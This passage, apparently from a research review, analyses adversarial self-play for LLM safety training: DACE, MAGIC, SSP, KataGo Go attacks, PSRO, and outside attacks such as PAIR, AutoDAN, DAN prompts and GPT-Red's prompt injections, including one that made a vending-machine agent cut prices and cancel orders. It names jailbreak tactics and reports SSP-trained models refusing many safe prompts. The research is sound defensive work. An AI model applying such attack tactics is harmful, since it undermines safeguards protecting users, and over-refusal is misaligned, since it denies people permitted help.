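which gives $p=8/19$, or about 42%. The attacker is indifferent between its tactics when the defender uses its role-play training with probability $10/19$, or about 53%. At that point every attack succeeds about 31% of the time.

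A developer could put this into practice by sending each request to one of the two defenders at random, but that would be poor protection. If the attempts were independent, someone who sent a role-play attack ten times would have about a 98% chance of succeeding at least once.

The defender does much better if one model can hold both defences. Suppose a third defender, a generalist, limits role-play attacks to 8% success and encoding attacks to 12%, so the attacker can never do better than 12%. A developer who always trains on the latest attack won't find this defender, because each specialist is slightly better against its own kind of attack (5% for role-play and 10% for encoding). The generalist is better only on a mixture. When half the attacks are of each kind, it fails on 10% of them, while the role-play specialist fails on 27.5% and the encoding specialist on 35%. The generalist is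 the best of the three whenever role-play makes up between about 4% and 93% of the attacks.

Whether training falls into cycles depends on whether the defender can hold several defences at once and whether its training data keeps including old attacks.

### DACE's measurements

Yu, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *DACE*, try to measure and fix both attack collapse and forgetting. DACE builds on MAGIC and shares some of its researchers. It keeps the separate models, the pre-trained attacker and the alternating phases of 15 steps, though the attacker now goes first. Yu and colleagues sort attacks into a grid of 12 categories of harm and the 10 styles from Rainbow Teaming, which makes 120 cells. They say the attacker has collapsed when

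$$\frac{H(p)}{\log 120}<\tau,$$

where $p$ is the spread of its attacks over the cells, $H$ is the entropy and $\tau$ is a chosen threshold. They measure forgetting between an earlier step $t_0$ and a later step $t$ as

$$F(t_0,t)=\mathbb E_{x\in\mathcal H_{t_0}}\big[\mathrm{ASR}_t(x)-\mathrm{ASR}_{t_0}(x)\big],$$

where $\mathcal H_{t_0}$ is the set of attacks that succeeded at step $t_0$. The defender has forgotten if $F$ exceeds a small tolerance.

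This definition of forgetting is too lenient because $\mathcal H_{t_0}$ contains only attacks that had just worked, so their success rate starts high. Suppose they succeed 60% of the time at $t_0$, 5% after the defender has trained on them, and 55% at the end. The defender has lost nearly all it learned, yet $F$ is −5 points. Comparing the final rate with the lowest rate in between would detect this loss.

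To prevent collapse, DACE gives the attacker a bonus for reaching neglected cells:

$$R_{\text{div}}(x)=\max\left(0,\ \frac{H(p_{\mathcal A\cup\{x\}})-H(p_{\mathcal A})}{\max_b\,[H(p_{\mathcal A\cup\{x_b\}})-H(p_{\mathcal A})]}\right).$$

$\mathcal A$ is the archive of successful attacks, and $x_b$ is a hypothetical attack in cell $b$. The numerator is how much the new attack evens out the archive, and the denominator is the most that any single attack could even it out. Dividing keeps the bonus from shrinking as the archive grows, since one more attack hardly changes a large archive. An attack in the emptiest cell always gets a bonus of 1, and an attack in a crowded cell gets 0. A failed attack gets half the bonus.

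The attacker generates a cell label before each attack, so it could label a familiar attack with a rare cell. To check for this, Yu and colleagues had a separate classifier relabel 4,000 attacks at each of three points in training. The classifier's labels matched the attacker's on both category and style 94% to 96% of the time, with no downward trend.

The archive also serves as the defender's replay pool. Each defender update uses 64 new attacks and 32 old ones. Whenever an old attack comes up, the defender answers it four times, and any unsafe answer counts as a success for the attack. After $s$ successes and $f$ failures, the estimated threat is

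$$\hat p=\frac{1+s}{2+s+f}.$$

A new attack enters the pool with one success, so its estimate starts at 2/3. The software shrinks both counts by 10% each round, because old results are less informative about a defender that keeps changing. It chooses the 32 attacks by Thompson sampling, which draws a random number for each attack from a distribution around its estimate and takes the attacks with the highest numbers. This favours attacks that still work, but the distribution is wider for attacks with few tests, so the software also retests uncertain ones. The pool adds about 25% to the number of responses the models generate in each round.

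Yu and colleagues then removed each part in turn, using Qwen2.5-7B. In the table below, "effective cells" is the effective number of tactics, described earlier, computed over the grid. The next three columns give the success rate of attacks taken from the archive around a given step against the final defender of the same run. The last two columns use WildJailbreak's disguised requests and XSTest's harmless ones.

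| Training | Effective cells at the end | Attacks from step 100 | From step 200 | From step 300 | ASR, WildJailbreak | Answered, XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the variety bonus | 12 | 9.4% | 11.2% | 11.7% | 15.0% | 92.4% |
| Without the replay pool | 70 | 24.5% | 20.1% | 12.8% | 16.0% | 90.0% |
| Full DACE | 75 | 7.3% | 7.8% | 8.1% | 6.8% | 94.0% |

Without the bonus, the archive never covered more than about 35% of the grid, but the defender still resisted old attacks fairly well. Without the pool, the attacks stayed varied, but attacks from step 100 succeeded more than three times as often as in the full run. They also worked better than attacks from step 300, as expected if the defender was forgetting earlier attacks.

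These figures could also mean that the defender saw each step-100 attack once and never learned to resist it. Testing the same attacks against defenders saved at steps 130 or 160 would distinguish this from forgetting, which requires the attacks' success rate to fall and then rise. The comparison between runs is also uneven, because each run has its own attacks and the defender with a replay pool had probably trained on some of the attacks in its own test. There was only one run of each kind.

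The two parts work better together. Adding only the replay pool to MAGIC lowered its attack success rate on WildJailbreak from 19.8% to 17.8%, while adding the pool last, to a system that already had the bonus, lowered it from 16.0% to 6.8%. This fits the two-tactic example, where training on old attacks helps the defender generalise only if the store contains more than one kind of attack. Adding the grid to MAGIC without the bonus barely changed the rate (19.3%).

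The size of the improvement depends heavily on the judge. Qwen3Guard supplied both the training reward and the figures above. When GPT-4o scored the same defenders, DACE's WildJailbreak ASR was 25.7% and MAGIC's was 26.2%, so the gap shrank from 13 points to half a point. With WildGuard as the judge, DACE kept a large lead (25.7% against 46.7%). Yu and colleagues acknowledge that the rates are not near zero under an independent judge, but note that DACE still beats MAGIC in 22 of 24 comparisons of attack success under the other two judges. DACE is probably a real improvement, but the Qwen3Guard figures exaggerate it.

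The bonus also diversified the attacker's own output less than the archive suggests. Over the last 15 steps, DACE's attacker visited 88% of the cells and MAGIC's visited 46%, but their entropies (3.46 and 3.38) correspond to about 32 and 29 effective cells. DACE's attacker visited many cells occasionally but still concentrated on a few. Occasional visits may be enough, since the pool keeps whatever the attacker finds.

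### Replay in Safety Self-Play

Safety Self-Play (SSP), the method in *Be Your Own Red Teamer*, also uses replay, but with one model as both attacker and defender. A judge scores each response from 1 (a refusal or a safe redirection) to 5 (full compliance), and SSP converts this score into a defender reward between 0 and 1. The attacker gets 1 minus that reward.

SSP keeps two pools of failures. One holds harmful goals for which the attacker failed to write a working attack, and the other holds attacks that the defender failed to resist. DACE's pool has no counterpart to the attacker's half. The priority of item $i$ is

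$$(1-\bar r_i)+c\sqrt{\frac{\ln N}{n_i+1}},$$

where $\bar r_i$ is the reward at its latest replay, $n_i$ is how many times it has come up, $N$ is the size of the pool and $c$ sets the weight on exploration. With 1,000 items and $c=0.5$, a total failure that has come up nine times scores about 1.42, while a milder failure (reward 0.4) that has never come up scores about 1.91. The milder one therefore goes first.

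The software deletes an item as soon as one replay reaches a reward threshold. Yu and colleagues object that a single lucky refusal can then remove a dangerous attack. In DACE, an attack fails a test only if all four responses to it are safe, and a new attack must fail two tests before it can be removed from the pool. If an attack works half the time, one response is safe with probability 50%, but all four are safe with probability of only about 6%. However, both methods stop checking an attack once they delete it, so they can't detect if the defender later forgets how to resist it unless the attacker finds it again.

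On Qwen2.5-7B, the automated attack PAIR succeeded 80.4% of the time against the original model, 5.5% after SSP without replay and 2.4% after full SSP, so most of the benefit came from self-play. Sampling the replay pool without the priority rule gave 4.5%. On Vicuna-7B, the priority rule made almost no difference against one attack (8.8% with it, 8.7% without). The experiment also can't show why replay helped, since replay gives the defender extra practice on hard prompts whether or not it would have forgotten them.

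SSP's safety scores don't reflect its side effects. It trained only on harmful goals, and afterwards the Qwen model refused 25.3% of the safe prompts in OR-Bench, a test of over-refusal. Rival defences refused more, but the results omit the original model's rate, so the increase from training is unknown. The Qwen model's score on MMLU also fell from 79.5% to 72.6%, and the Llama model's score on GSM8K fell from 84.5% to 75.3%.

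*Be Your Own Red Teamer* claims that self-play alone keeps attacks varied, with no reward for variety. Its evidence is Self-BLEU, which measures how similar the attacks' wording is. MAGIC's attacks also looked reasonably varied by that measure, although they missed more than half of DACE's grid. SSP's attacker may have avoided collapse, but showing that would require a count of its tactics.

### Runs that did not cycle

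None of the language-model runs described so far shows a complete cycle, and several show fairly steady progress instead. In the SEAS cross-play table, the original attacker did steadily worse against successive defenders, and later attackers beat earlier defenders more often. However, SEAS ran for only three rounds, which leaves little time for forgetting. GPT-Red's training partner also improved fairly steadily on held-out tests.

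DACE's cross-play covers more of the training and shows the same pattern. Attackers and defenders both improved against every fixed opponent. When defenders faced attackers from earlier rounds, the ASR never exceeded 1.88%. But the rates between matched opponents ranged only from 1.56% to 3.44%, or 5 to 11 successes on HarmBench's 320 plain requests. Differences this small are weak evidence for or against progress.

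DACE's low success rates were not due to a weakened attacker. Its attacker's average success rate against four models it had never trained with rose from 63.5% at step 150 to 67.7% at step 300. The rate for MAGIC's attacker fell from 43.9% to 14.3%, below the 33.5% of an untrained attacker. Its success rate against its own defender also fell, from 7.7% to 3.8%. Wen and colleagues interpreted their attacker's slowing as a sign of equilibrium, but this decline makes that less likely. MAGIC's attacker may have run short of successes to learn from, as MART's did, and lost some of its earlier skills.

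There is better evidence for collapse and attacker decline in language models than for cycling. One reason may be that defences overlap, so a defender that learns to look for harmful intent behind a fictional story probably also gets better at handling encoded requests. Another may be that each new defender usually starts from the previous one, with a penalty for large changes. However, nobody seems to have run hundreds of rounds without replay and published a cross-play table for each tactic, which is where a cycle would be easiest to see.

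### Go: steady progress that did not produce robustness

The best-studied parallel is the board game Go, where the rules decide who won, so there is no judge to fool. KataGo, an open-source Go program, learned by playing against itself and plays far better than any human. In 2023, Tony Wang and others trained an adversary that beat KataGo in 97% of games but loses to human amateurs. The adversary lures KataGo into building a ring of connected stones, then surrounds and captures the ring. Researchers call this the cyclic attack because of the ring's shape, not because of any connection to cycling in training.

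In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tried to remove the weakness with nine rounds of alternating training. In each round, KataGo played 18% of its games against the frozen latest adversary and the rest against itself. Then a new adversary trained against the frozen KataGo.

The cross-play table showed no cycling and little forgetting. With at least 16 visits (a measure of how much the program searches before each move), each new version of KataGo usually beat the adversary it had trained against and all earlier adversaries. Each new adversary beat earlier versions of KataGo. Tseng and colleagues attribute KataGo's limited forgetting to its training window, which was large enough to include games from all previous rounds and so worked as a replay pool.

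Yet the final KataGo still lost to attackers it had not trained against. The table includes two other defences that Tseng and colleagues tested. For one, KataGo's developer had added hand-picked positions from cyclic attacks to its normal training. For the other, Tseng and colleagues built a new program with a vision transformer, a different kind of neural network. More visits make the program stronger, and 64 are already enough for superhuman play.

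| Defended program | New attacker | Visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| After nine rounds | Ninth in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| After nine rounds | Fresh, from an early checkpoint | 512 | 81% |
| After nine rounds | Fresh, from an early checkpoint | 4,096 | 4% |
| Hand-picked positions, December 2023 | Cyclic | 4,096 | 65% |
| Hand-picked positions, December 2023 | "Gift" attack | 512 | 91% |
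| Hand-picked positions, May 2024 | Cyclic, with a larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Vision transformer | Cyclic | 65,536 | 78% |

The fresh attacker needed less than 5% of the compute that had gone into the defended program. Its weak result at 4,096 visits shows that the nine rounds did make KataGo harder to beat. Search also helped the December 2023 network. At 65,536 visits, it lost only 27% of games to the same cyclic attacker, according to *Beyond the Board*, a summary from FAR.AI, the institute behind much of the work.

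Most of the successful attacks were still cyclic. They differed in the size and position of the ring and in the stones inside it, which hardly matters to a human player. KataGo's developer made the same point about the later attacks in a comment on *Beyond the Board*. KataGo had learned to resist each version it encountered without learning the general idea that a ring of stones can be captured. The gift attack was an exception. In that attack, KataGo gives away two stones, and a rule against repeating positions then stops it from recapturing.

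So joint training can fail without cycling. In Go, each side improved on its earlier versions, but nine rounds were too few to cover the space of possible variations. A cross-play table of saved models could not have revealed this, because all the saved attackers came from the same line of training.

Three of the adversaries did poorly against the versions of KataGo they had trained to beat, which could have been mistaken for a sign that training had converged and KataGo had become robust. The ninth adversary, which trained for longer, beat those versions too, so Tseng and colleagues conclude that the three had got stuck.

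Go is not a perfect guide to language models, because a language model can always refuse, while a Go program has to keep playing. But Tseng and colleagues chose Go because it should be an easy case, with a small set of legal moves and an exact measure of success. They also suspect that self-play itself contributes to the weakness, since programs with different network designs share it. A player has little reason to explore when its opponent reasons the same way. That concern applies directly to schemes such as Self-RedTeam and SSP.

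The results are from 2024, and newer KataGo networks may resist these particular attacks. That would not show that they can resist new ones, since the networks in the table had also learned to resist earlier attacks before a new one beat them.

### What game-playing AI suggests

Game researchers have dealt with cycles by training each player against more than the latest version of its opponent. The oldest method is fictitious play, which George Brown proposed in 1951. Each player finds the best response to the average of the opponent's past play. In two-player zero-sum games, the average strategies approach an equilibrium even if the players' moves keep changing.

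Sampling all past attacks equally from a replay pool implements the defender's side of fictitious play. In the two-tactic example, the pool soon contains both kinds of attack, and the generalist becomes the best response. ARLAS gets a similar effect by drawing attackers from all earlier iterations. DACE and SSP depart from fictitious play by favouring attacks that still work, which suits a developer who cares more about the worst remaining weakness than about the average attack.

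Policy-space response oracles (PSRO) choose the mixture of past opponents more carefully:

1. Keep a population of saved attackers and a population of saved defenders, and play every attacker against every defender.
2. Treat the resulting table as a small game and compute its equilibrium mixture.
3. Train a new attacker against the mixture of defenders, and a new defender against the mixture of attackers.
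4. Add both to the populations and repeat until new players gain almost nothing.

With the two specialists in the population, step 2 gives the 42% role-play mixture from earlier. A new defender trained against that mixture could reach about 10% by becoming the generalist, while either specialist would stay at 31%. The next attacker would have to find a third tactic. The solver for Ma and colleagues' Red Teaming Game follows a similar plan.

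League training, which DeepMind used for its StarCraft program AlphaStar, adds specialists called exploiters. The main players practise against a large set of current and past opponents, while the exploiters train to find weaknesses in the main players or in the league as a whole. The software periodically resets the exploiters to an earlier model that had learned from human games. For safety training, the main player would be the defender, and the exploiters would be fresh attackers that stop it from relying on the blind spots of one line of attackers. Active Attacks already resets its attacker in this way, but without a league. GPT-Red applies the idea to the attacker, which faces many defenders at once.

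Tseng and colleagues suggest PSRO as a possible route to robust Go programs, but they did not test it. For language models, both the cross-play and the storage are manageable. Playing ten attackers against ten defenders on 320 requests produces 32,000 exchanges, about a quarter of what SEAS generates in one round. Ten copies of a 7-billion-parameter model take about 140 GB, and ten rank-16 adapters take under 2 GB.

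Training the new opponents takes most of the compute. In Go, the attack side of the nine rounds used 18 times as much compute as the defence side. Using a population also means training more attackers, and training one like GPT-Red already takes about as much compute as a production training run. PSRO also returns a mixture of defenders, while a developer wants to release one model. Serving the mixture would expose users to the problem of repeated attempts described earlier, so the developer would have to train a single model to match the best of the population.

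A replay pool avoids most of this overhead because it stores prompts instead of models. DACE's holds at most 4,000 attacks and takes up no GPU memory. But unlike a saved attacker, a replay pool can't write new versions of old tactics for new requests. The Go results suggest this difference matters, since KataGo could beat every opponent in its memory and still lose to a slightly different ring. Keeping a few old attackers as adapters and letting them write fresh attacks would be a compromise with little overhead. It would protect the defender against variations that those attackers can still produce, but not against ones that only a new attacker would find.

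## Attackers from outside the training game

A defender can win nearly every exchange in training and still be easy to attack. By the end of training, Liu and colleagues' Self-RedTeam defenders gave almost no harmful replies to their own attacker, yet the Qwen2.5-7B version still responded harmfully to 48.9% of WildJailbreak's disguised requests. The win rate in training depends on the attacker as much as on the defender. An attacker that no longer has successes to learn from, or that has the same blind spots as the defender, will lose even to a weak defender. Showing that a defender is robust therefore requires testing it against attackers that had no part in its training.

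### Four kinds of test

Tests differ mainly in how far the attacker can adapt to the particular defender. The table runs from least adaptation to most.

| Test | What the attacker can adapt to | Jointly trained defenders tested this way |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed benchmark | Nothing, because the prompts are older than the defender | Nearly all |
| Published attack method, run afresh | The defender's replies during the attack | Self-RedTeam, MAGIC, CHASE, MTSA, Safety Self-Play, Lifelong Safety Alignment |
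| New attacker trained on the frozen defender | The outcomes of thousands of attempts | KataGo, the Go program |
| People attacking the finished defender | Anything they can work out | Apparently none with a published success rate |

A fixed benchmark can be easier than it looks. Liu and colleagues' adversarial HarmBench test has 1,500 prompts from 15 attack methods, ten of which tailor each prompt to a target model. But HarmBench's creators generated the prompts in advance, against 22 models such as Llama 2 and Vicuna, and a prompt tailored to Llama 2 may not work on a Qwen model. Liu and colleagues also set the sampling temperature to zero, so the defender gives only its most likely reply. A real attacker can repeat a request many times and needs only one bad reply. Bullwinkel and colleagues measure their defenders' resistance to attack with four benchmarks of this general kind.

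Published attack methods adapt during the test, but their designers didn't have the defender being tested in mind. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, argue that neither kind of test supports a claim of robustness. They took 12 published defences, most of which had originally reported attack success rates near zero, and attacked each with the method they thought most likely to work. They drew on gradient methods, reinforcement learning, automated search and human attackers. The attacks broke all 12 defences, and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

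Two of those defences, Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, help a model keep to the user's task when it reads untrusted text. Fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time, while a search tuned to each defence succeeded more than 95% of the time. Nasr and colleagues checked every attack by hand to make sure it had not just exploited a flaw in the scoring.

Three of the 12 defences had trained on attacks, but those attacks came from fixed rules and optimisation procedures, not from an attacker that was learning at the same time. So the result doesn't show how a jointly trained defender would do. The closest evidence comes from the Go experiments, in which a new attacker beat a program that had been through nine rounds of joint training.

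None of the language-model schemes described earlier appears to have been tested against an attacker trained from scratch on the finished defender. The closest tests continued training an existing attacker or repeated the search that had supplied the training attacks. A lack of compute hardly justifies this omission in the smaller projects, since a Self-RedTeam run takes a few hours on four GPUs and a fresh attacker should need about as much. For GPT-5.6, the equivalent test would be to resume GPT-Red's training against the released model.

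How much compute the tester should spend is debatable. Nasr and colleagues give their attackers a large budget because they want to know whether a defence can be broken at all, not how hard it is to break. They would not call a defence secure if a cluster of GPUs could break it in a day. That is the right standard for a claim of robustness. It is less useful for choosing between two defenders that both eventually fail, because a developer would want to know how many attempts each one withstands.

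The table's order is also not a strict ranking of difficulty. After one round, the defender in Lifelong Safety Alignment resisted its own trained attacker almost completely, but one published attack still succeeded against it almost every time. Developers therefore still need to run the other tests after a model passes a more adaptive one.

### Self-RedTeam against outside attacks

Liu and colleagues ran three published attack methods against their Qwen defenders. PAIR rewrites its prompt after each failure and often succeeds in fewer than twenty attempts. AutoDAN uses a genetic algorithm to produce readable jailbreaks, keeping and recombining the ones that work best. In X-Teaming, the multi-turn attack described earlier, GPT-4o plans each conversation and a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model conducts it over three turns. The HarmBench classifier judged PAIR and AutoDAN, and GPT-4o judged X-Teaming.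 Neither judge was used in the training. The table gives attack success rates in percent, before and after self-play with SFT.

| Attack | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-Teaming | 88 → 62 | 88 → 80 | 76 → 66 |
| PAIR | 29.7 → 14.8 | 30.5 → 18.5 | 21.8 → 10.8 |
| AutoDAN | 51.8 → 45.2 | 55.5 → 33.6 | 17.0 → 10.5 |

PAIR's success rate fell by between 39% and 50% of its starting value. On the two larger models, AutoDAN's fell by nearly 40%, and X-Teaming's by only 9% and 13%. On the 3-billion-parameter model, AutoDAN's fell less than X-Teaming's, by 13% compared with 30%. The X-Teaming test used only 50 requests, so chance could explain the drops of four and five requests on the two larger models. Chance is a much less likely explanation for the drop of 13 on the smallest model.

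X-Teaming is strong partly because it gets ten plans for each request, and the reported rates are consistent with counting an attack as successful if any one plan works. If the plans succeeded independently and equally often, a rate of 88% would mean that about 19% of plans work, while 80% would mean 15% and 62% would mean 9%. By that estimate, training halved each plan's chance of success on the smallest model but cut it by only about a fifth on the other two. These drops are still smaller than the drop for PAIR. The most likely reason is that Self-RedTeam trains on single prompts, so its defenders never practise noticing where a conversation is heading.

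The DAN ("Do Anything Now") benchmark tests resistance to jailbreak prompts that people wrote and used on real chatbots. The table gives the percentage of these prompts that drew a harmful response.

| Training | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.7 | 39.0 | 21.7 | 54.0 |
| Static | 18.6 | 12.4 | 12.2 | 19.7 |
| Self-play | 12.7 | 5.8 | 4.0 | 24.6 |
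| Static + SFT | 32.8 | 21.4 | 10.4 | 23.0 |
| Self-play + SFT | 33.0 | 22.2 | 10.6 | 23.9 |

In the versions with SFT, which Liu and colleagues recommend, static training beats self-play on all four models, but by less than a point each time. Without SFT, self-play is clearly better on the Qwen models and worse on Llama. So on Qwen, practice against a learning attacker taught some resistance to human jailbreaks, but adding SFT, which trains the model toward its old conversational answers, removed the advantage. Leaving SFT out lowers chat quality, as described earlier.

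Liu and colleagues count DAN among the tests that don't depend on a guard model, since its prompts come with their own labels. But the labels only mark the prompts as harmful, so a classifier still has to judge the answer, and in their set-up it processes at most the first 512 tokens.

### The same defender with a different score

La Malfa and colleagues measured a much higher attack success rate for Self-RedTeam's 7-billion-parameter defender on WildJailbreak than Liu and colleagues had reported. They don't discuss the difference, but comparing the two groups' scores on several tests narrows down the possible causes.

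| Test | Original Qwen2.5-7B, first report | Original Qwen2.5-7B, re-scored | Self-RedTeam, first report | Self-RedTeam, re-scored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildJailbreak, disguised | 86.4 | 89.7 | 48.9 | 72.6 |
| DAN | 39.0 | 61.3 | 22.2 | 42.3 |
| WildGuardTest, disguised | 30.3 | 27.9 | 17.9 | 17.8 |
| HarmBench, attacks | 27.8 | 23.4 | 16.1 | 15.6 |

On DAN, the re-scored rates are 20 to 22 points higher for both models. Training can't explain that, so the two groups must have run or scored the test differently. On WildJailbreak, the original model's rate barely changes, but the trained model's rises by 24 points. The pattern is the same at the other sizes: the trained models scored 35 points worse at 3 billion parameters and 29 points worse at 14 billion, while the originals scored 8 and 10 points worse. Something specific to the trained defenders made them weaker in the second set of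 tests.

One possible cause is the hidden reasoning. According to the *Model Card for Self-RedTeam-Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct*, users can either run the defender with a template that asks it to reason first or prompt it directly like any other model. Liu and colleagues' test settings allow 8,192 tokens for the reasoning and answer together, and their software then removes the reasoning. La Malfa and colleagues used the default prompts of the Ai2 safety toolkit. If those prompts leave out the template, the defender was answering in a mode its training had not covered.

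The explanation fits WildJailbreak at all three sizes, but it doesn't explain why the re-scored defender did just as well as before on WildGuardTest and HarmBench. A difference in the saved checkpoint or in software settings could also have contributed. Running one checkpoint with and without the template on the same prompts would settle the question. If the template matters, anyone who deploys the model without it loses much of the protection, and an attacker who has the weights can leave it out.

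Other measurements are closer to the first report's. When Wen and colleagues tested MAGIC, they found that Self-RedTeam cut the rate on WildJailbreak from 70.1% to 44.2%. Wizwand's *Safety Evaluation on WJB*, a web page that collects benchmark results, lists a drop from 85.9% to 41.1%, apparently from Bullwinkel and colleagues' experiments. The relative reductions are 43% in the first report, 37% in Wen and colleagues' tests, 52% in Wizwand's list and 19% in the re-scoring. The re-scoring is the outlier, but it isn't necessarily wrong.

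This problem is less likely to distort La Malfa and colleagues' comparison with their own method. They trained their defenders with the same reasoning template and tested both kinds of defender under the same default prompts, so a missing template would have put both at a disadvantage.

Differences like these are a good reason not to rank defenders by figures from separate papers. *Peer Pressure* (2026), which trains whole populations of attackers and defenders, reports a fall in attack success rate from 36.0% to 4.6%. It compares this with the fall from 36.5% to 2.3% that Wen and colleagues report, but draws no conclusion because the two procedures differ.

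### How human attacks differ

WildTeaming, a 2024 project by Liwei Jiang and others, collected jailbreak tactics from real conversations between users and chatbots. Its list of 35 tactics includes acting as an evil bot, supplying a detailed context, using coded language and implying the harm without stating it. The researchers then automatically rewrote plain requests using these tactics to produce the WildJailbreak dataset.

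The tactics that Liu and colleagues counted, described earlier, come from this list. The three leading tactics were followed by moral justification of the harmful request (10.7% of the self-play attacks) and coded language (6.7%). These five tactics account for 99% of the sample. The other 30 include acting as an evil bot, the tactic closest to the DAN prompts. Its rarity may be why self-play with SFT did no better than static training on DAN, although the Qwen results without SFT suggest that defenders can learn to resist personas without seeing many.

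GPT-4o labeled only the main tactic in each prompt, so the count would have missed personas used as a secondary tactic. Every label also had to come from a list of human tactics, so the count can show which of those the machine underused but not whether it invented new ones.

The best-known attack that a machine may have invented comes from GPT-Red, and it imitates the target's own reasoning. MIT Technology Review reports that a separate team found a very similar attack at around the same time, in a contest that OpenAI launched in August 2025. OpenAI claims that GPT-Red found it first, but people were also able to find it.

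**Length.** The length of machine-written attacks depends heavily on how developers train the attacker. Self-RedTeam's short attacks mostly restate the harmful request, while the longer ones from La Malfa and colleagues' attackers add a scenario and a pretext. La Malfa and colleagues credit their attackers' success largely to this length and to varied wording. They did not measure human-written attacks in the same way, so their figures can't show whether people write longer prompts than machines.

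Machines can search on a scale that no person would attempt. GCG, a gradient-based method that looks for a 20-token string to add to a prompt, usually runs 500 steps of 512 queries each, or 256,000 queries in all. But Nasr and colleagues report that human experts routinely outperform such methods. Text is hard to search by gradient because a small change in wording can have a large and unpredictable effect. With image classifiers, by contrast, algorithms that needed little compute beat anything people could do by hand.

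An attacker trained by reinforcement learning makes better use of its persistence. Dylan Hunn, one of GPT-Red's creators, told MIT Technology Review that GPT-Red is extremely persistent in trying variations of an attack to find the most effective one. People are less patient, but they can make up for it by working in large numbers. Nasr and colleagues' contest drew more than 500 participants, who found 265 successful attacks on Spotlighting and 178 on Prompt Sandwiching. The participants succeeded in every scenario, while the fixed attacks succeeded in none.

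People can easily hold a conversation, notice a half-answer and follow up on it. Automated attackers are worse at this, partly because of how developers have trained them. SEMA, for example, writes all its messages in advance, without seeing the target's replies. Bullwinkel and colleagues compare SEMA with their own attacker, which reads each reply before writing the next message. This is closer to what a person does. GPT-Red is also weak at this kind of conversation, as noted earlier, and it is not yet good at hiding instructions in images.

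### GPT-Red against people

The strongest claim for machine attackers comes from OpenAI, which built an internal copy of a 2025 indirect prompt injection contest where people tried to hijack agents in prescribed scenarios. Against GPT-5.1, GPT-Red found a successful attack in 84% of the scenarios, compared with 13% for the human contestants. The scenarios and goals differed from those in GPT-Red's training, so memorised answers don't explain the result.

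The comparison is less even than it appears. OpenAI's announcement doesn't state how many people took part, how long they spent or how many attempts each side made. The share of scenarios that an attacker breaks depends heavily on the number of attempts. If every attempt, human or machine, had a 2% chance of success, seven attempts per scenario would break 13% of the scenarios and 91 attempts would break 84%. Thirteen times as many attempts could therefore produce the whole gap, even with equal skill. GPT-Red may well be more skilled, but showing that would require success rates at equal numbers of attempts.

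GPT-Red also had more practice against its opponent, since its training partners probably included GPT-5.1 or close relatives. The contest suited its strengths too, because an indirect injection is usually one piece of text planted in one place. The 84% doesn't show how GPT-Red would compare with people in attacks that use a long conversation or an image.

Two other tests of GPT-Red had no human competitors. One target was an agent running a vending machine in OpenAI's office. GPT-Red received a description of the system and practised on a simulation in which it could see the agent's actions. Its attack then achieved all three of its goals on the live machine, including cutting the price of an expensive item to $0.50 and cancelling another customer's order. This shows that attacks can carry over from a good simulation to a real product, although few outsiders would have such a simulation.

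The other test used ten scenarios in which the attacker tried to steal data through a coding agent built on GPT-5.4 mini. GPT-Red succeeded in more scenarios and used fewer tokens than GPT-5.5 working only from instructions. GPT-Red started from GPT-5.5, so the difference is probably due to its attack training.

Nasr and colleagues found that people beat automated attacks, and OpenAI found the reverse, but both can be true. The automated methods that Nasr and colleagues criticise are mostly public ones run with modest compute, while GPT-Red used about as much compute as the reinforcement learning for a production model. The people in Nasr and colleagues' contest also attacked different systems with different defences. For prompt injection in a single piece of text, an automated attacker with very large compute has probably overtaken the typical contestant. An academic attacker with much less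 compute has not necessarily done so, and most jointly trained defenders have only faced attackers of that kind.

### What human seeds can repair

A developer can try to combine human and machine attackers by starting the machine from human attacks. This helps most clearly at the beginning of training. In *Peer Pressure*, an attack earns a reward only if it keeps to the subject and the frozen target answers harmfully. An untrained model's generic rewrites rarely meet both conditions. The method compares two matched attackers, so when both score zero, neither has anything to learn from. The researchers therefore first taught the attacker six families of tactics. After that, 41% of its attacks earned the reward, above the 25% they required before starting joint training.

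Human seeds can also fill gaps in coverage. WildJailbreak's training set includes 82,728 disguised harmful prompts based on tactics from real users, so a developer could use it to introduce tactics that Self-RedTeam's attacker never developed. OpenAI also starts from people's attacks, giving one to GPT-Red and asking for all its variations. This is a sensible division of labour, because a person only has to supply the idea and the model can generate the hundreds of versions a defender needs to learn more than one wording. In Go, new versions of a familiar attack kept beating KataGo.

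Seeding an attacker with human tactics does not stop it from later narrowing the range of attacks it uses. MAGIC's attacker narrowed its range even after learning 20 strategies, so the developer also needs a replay pool or a variety bonus to keep the human tactics in use.

Seeds also go out of date. Most available jailbreaks target older models, and the human-written attacks from the prompt-injection contest all failed against GPT-5.6. The underlying tactics may last longer than the texts, but a collection can't contain tactics invented after it was compiled. A collection of single prompts also can't teach an attacker to hold a conversation. That would require full transcripts of human attacks, or training in which the attacker responds to the target's replies, as in Bullwinkel and colleagues' method.

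Finally, seeding can make the tests unreliable. If the attacker learns from WildJailbreak's disguised prompts, the defender trains on the same tactics that WildJailbreak's test set contains, so a good score no longer measures resistance to outsiders. A developer could avoid this by splitting the data by tactic, for example seeding the attacker with 20 of WildTeaming's 35 tactics and testing the defender on the other 15. Those 15 would still date from 2024, so finding out what people would try against the current model requires asking people to attack it. Jessica Ji, an AI security analyst at Georgetown University, told MIT Technology Review that it would be useful to know where human testing is most needed. GPT-Red's known weaknesses include long conversations and images, so human testing could start there.
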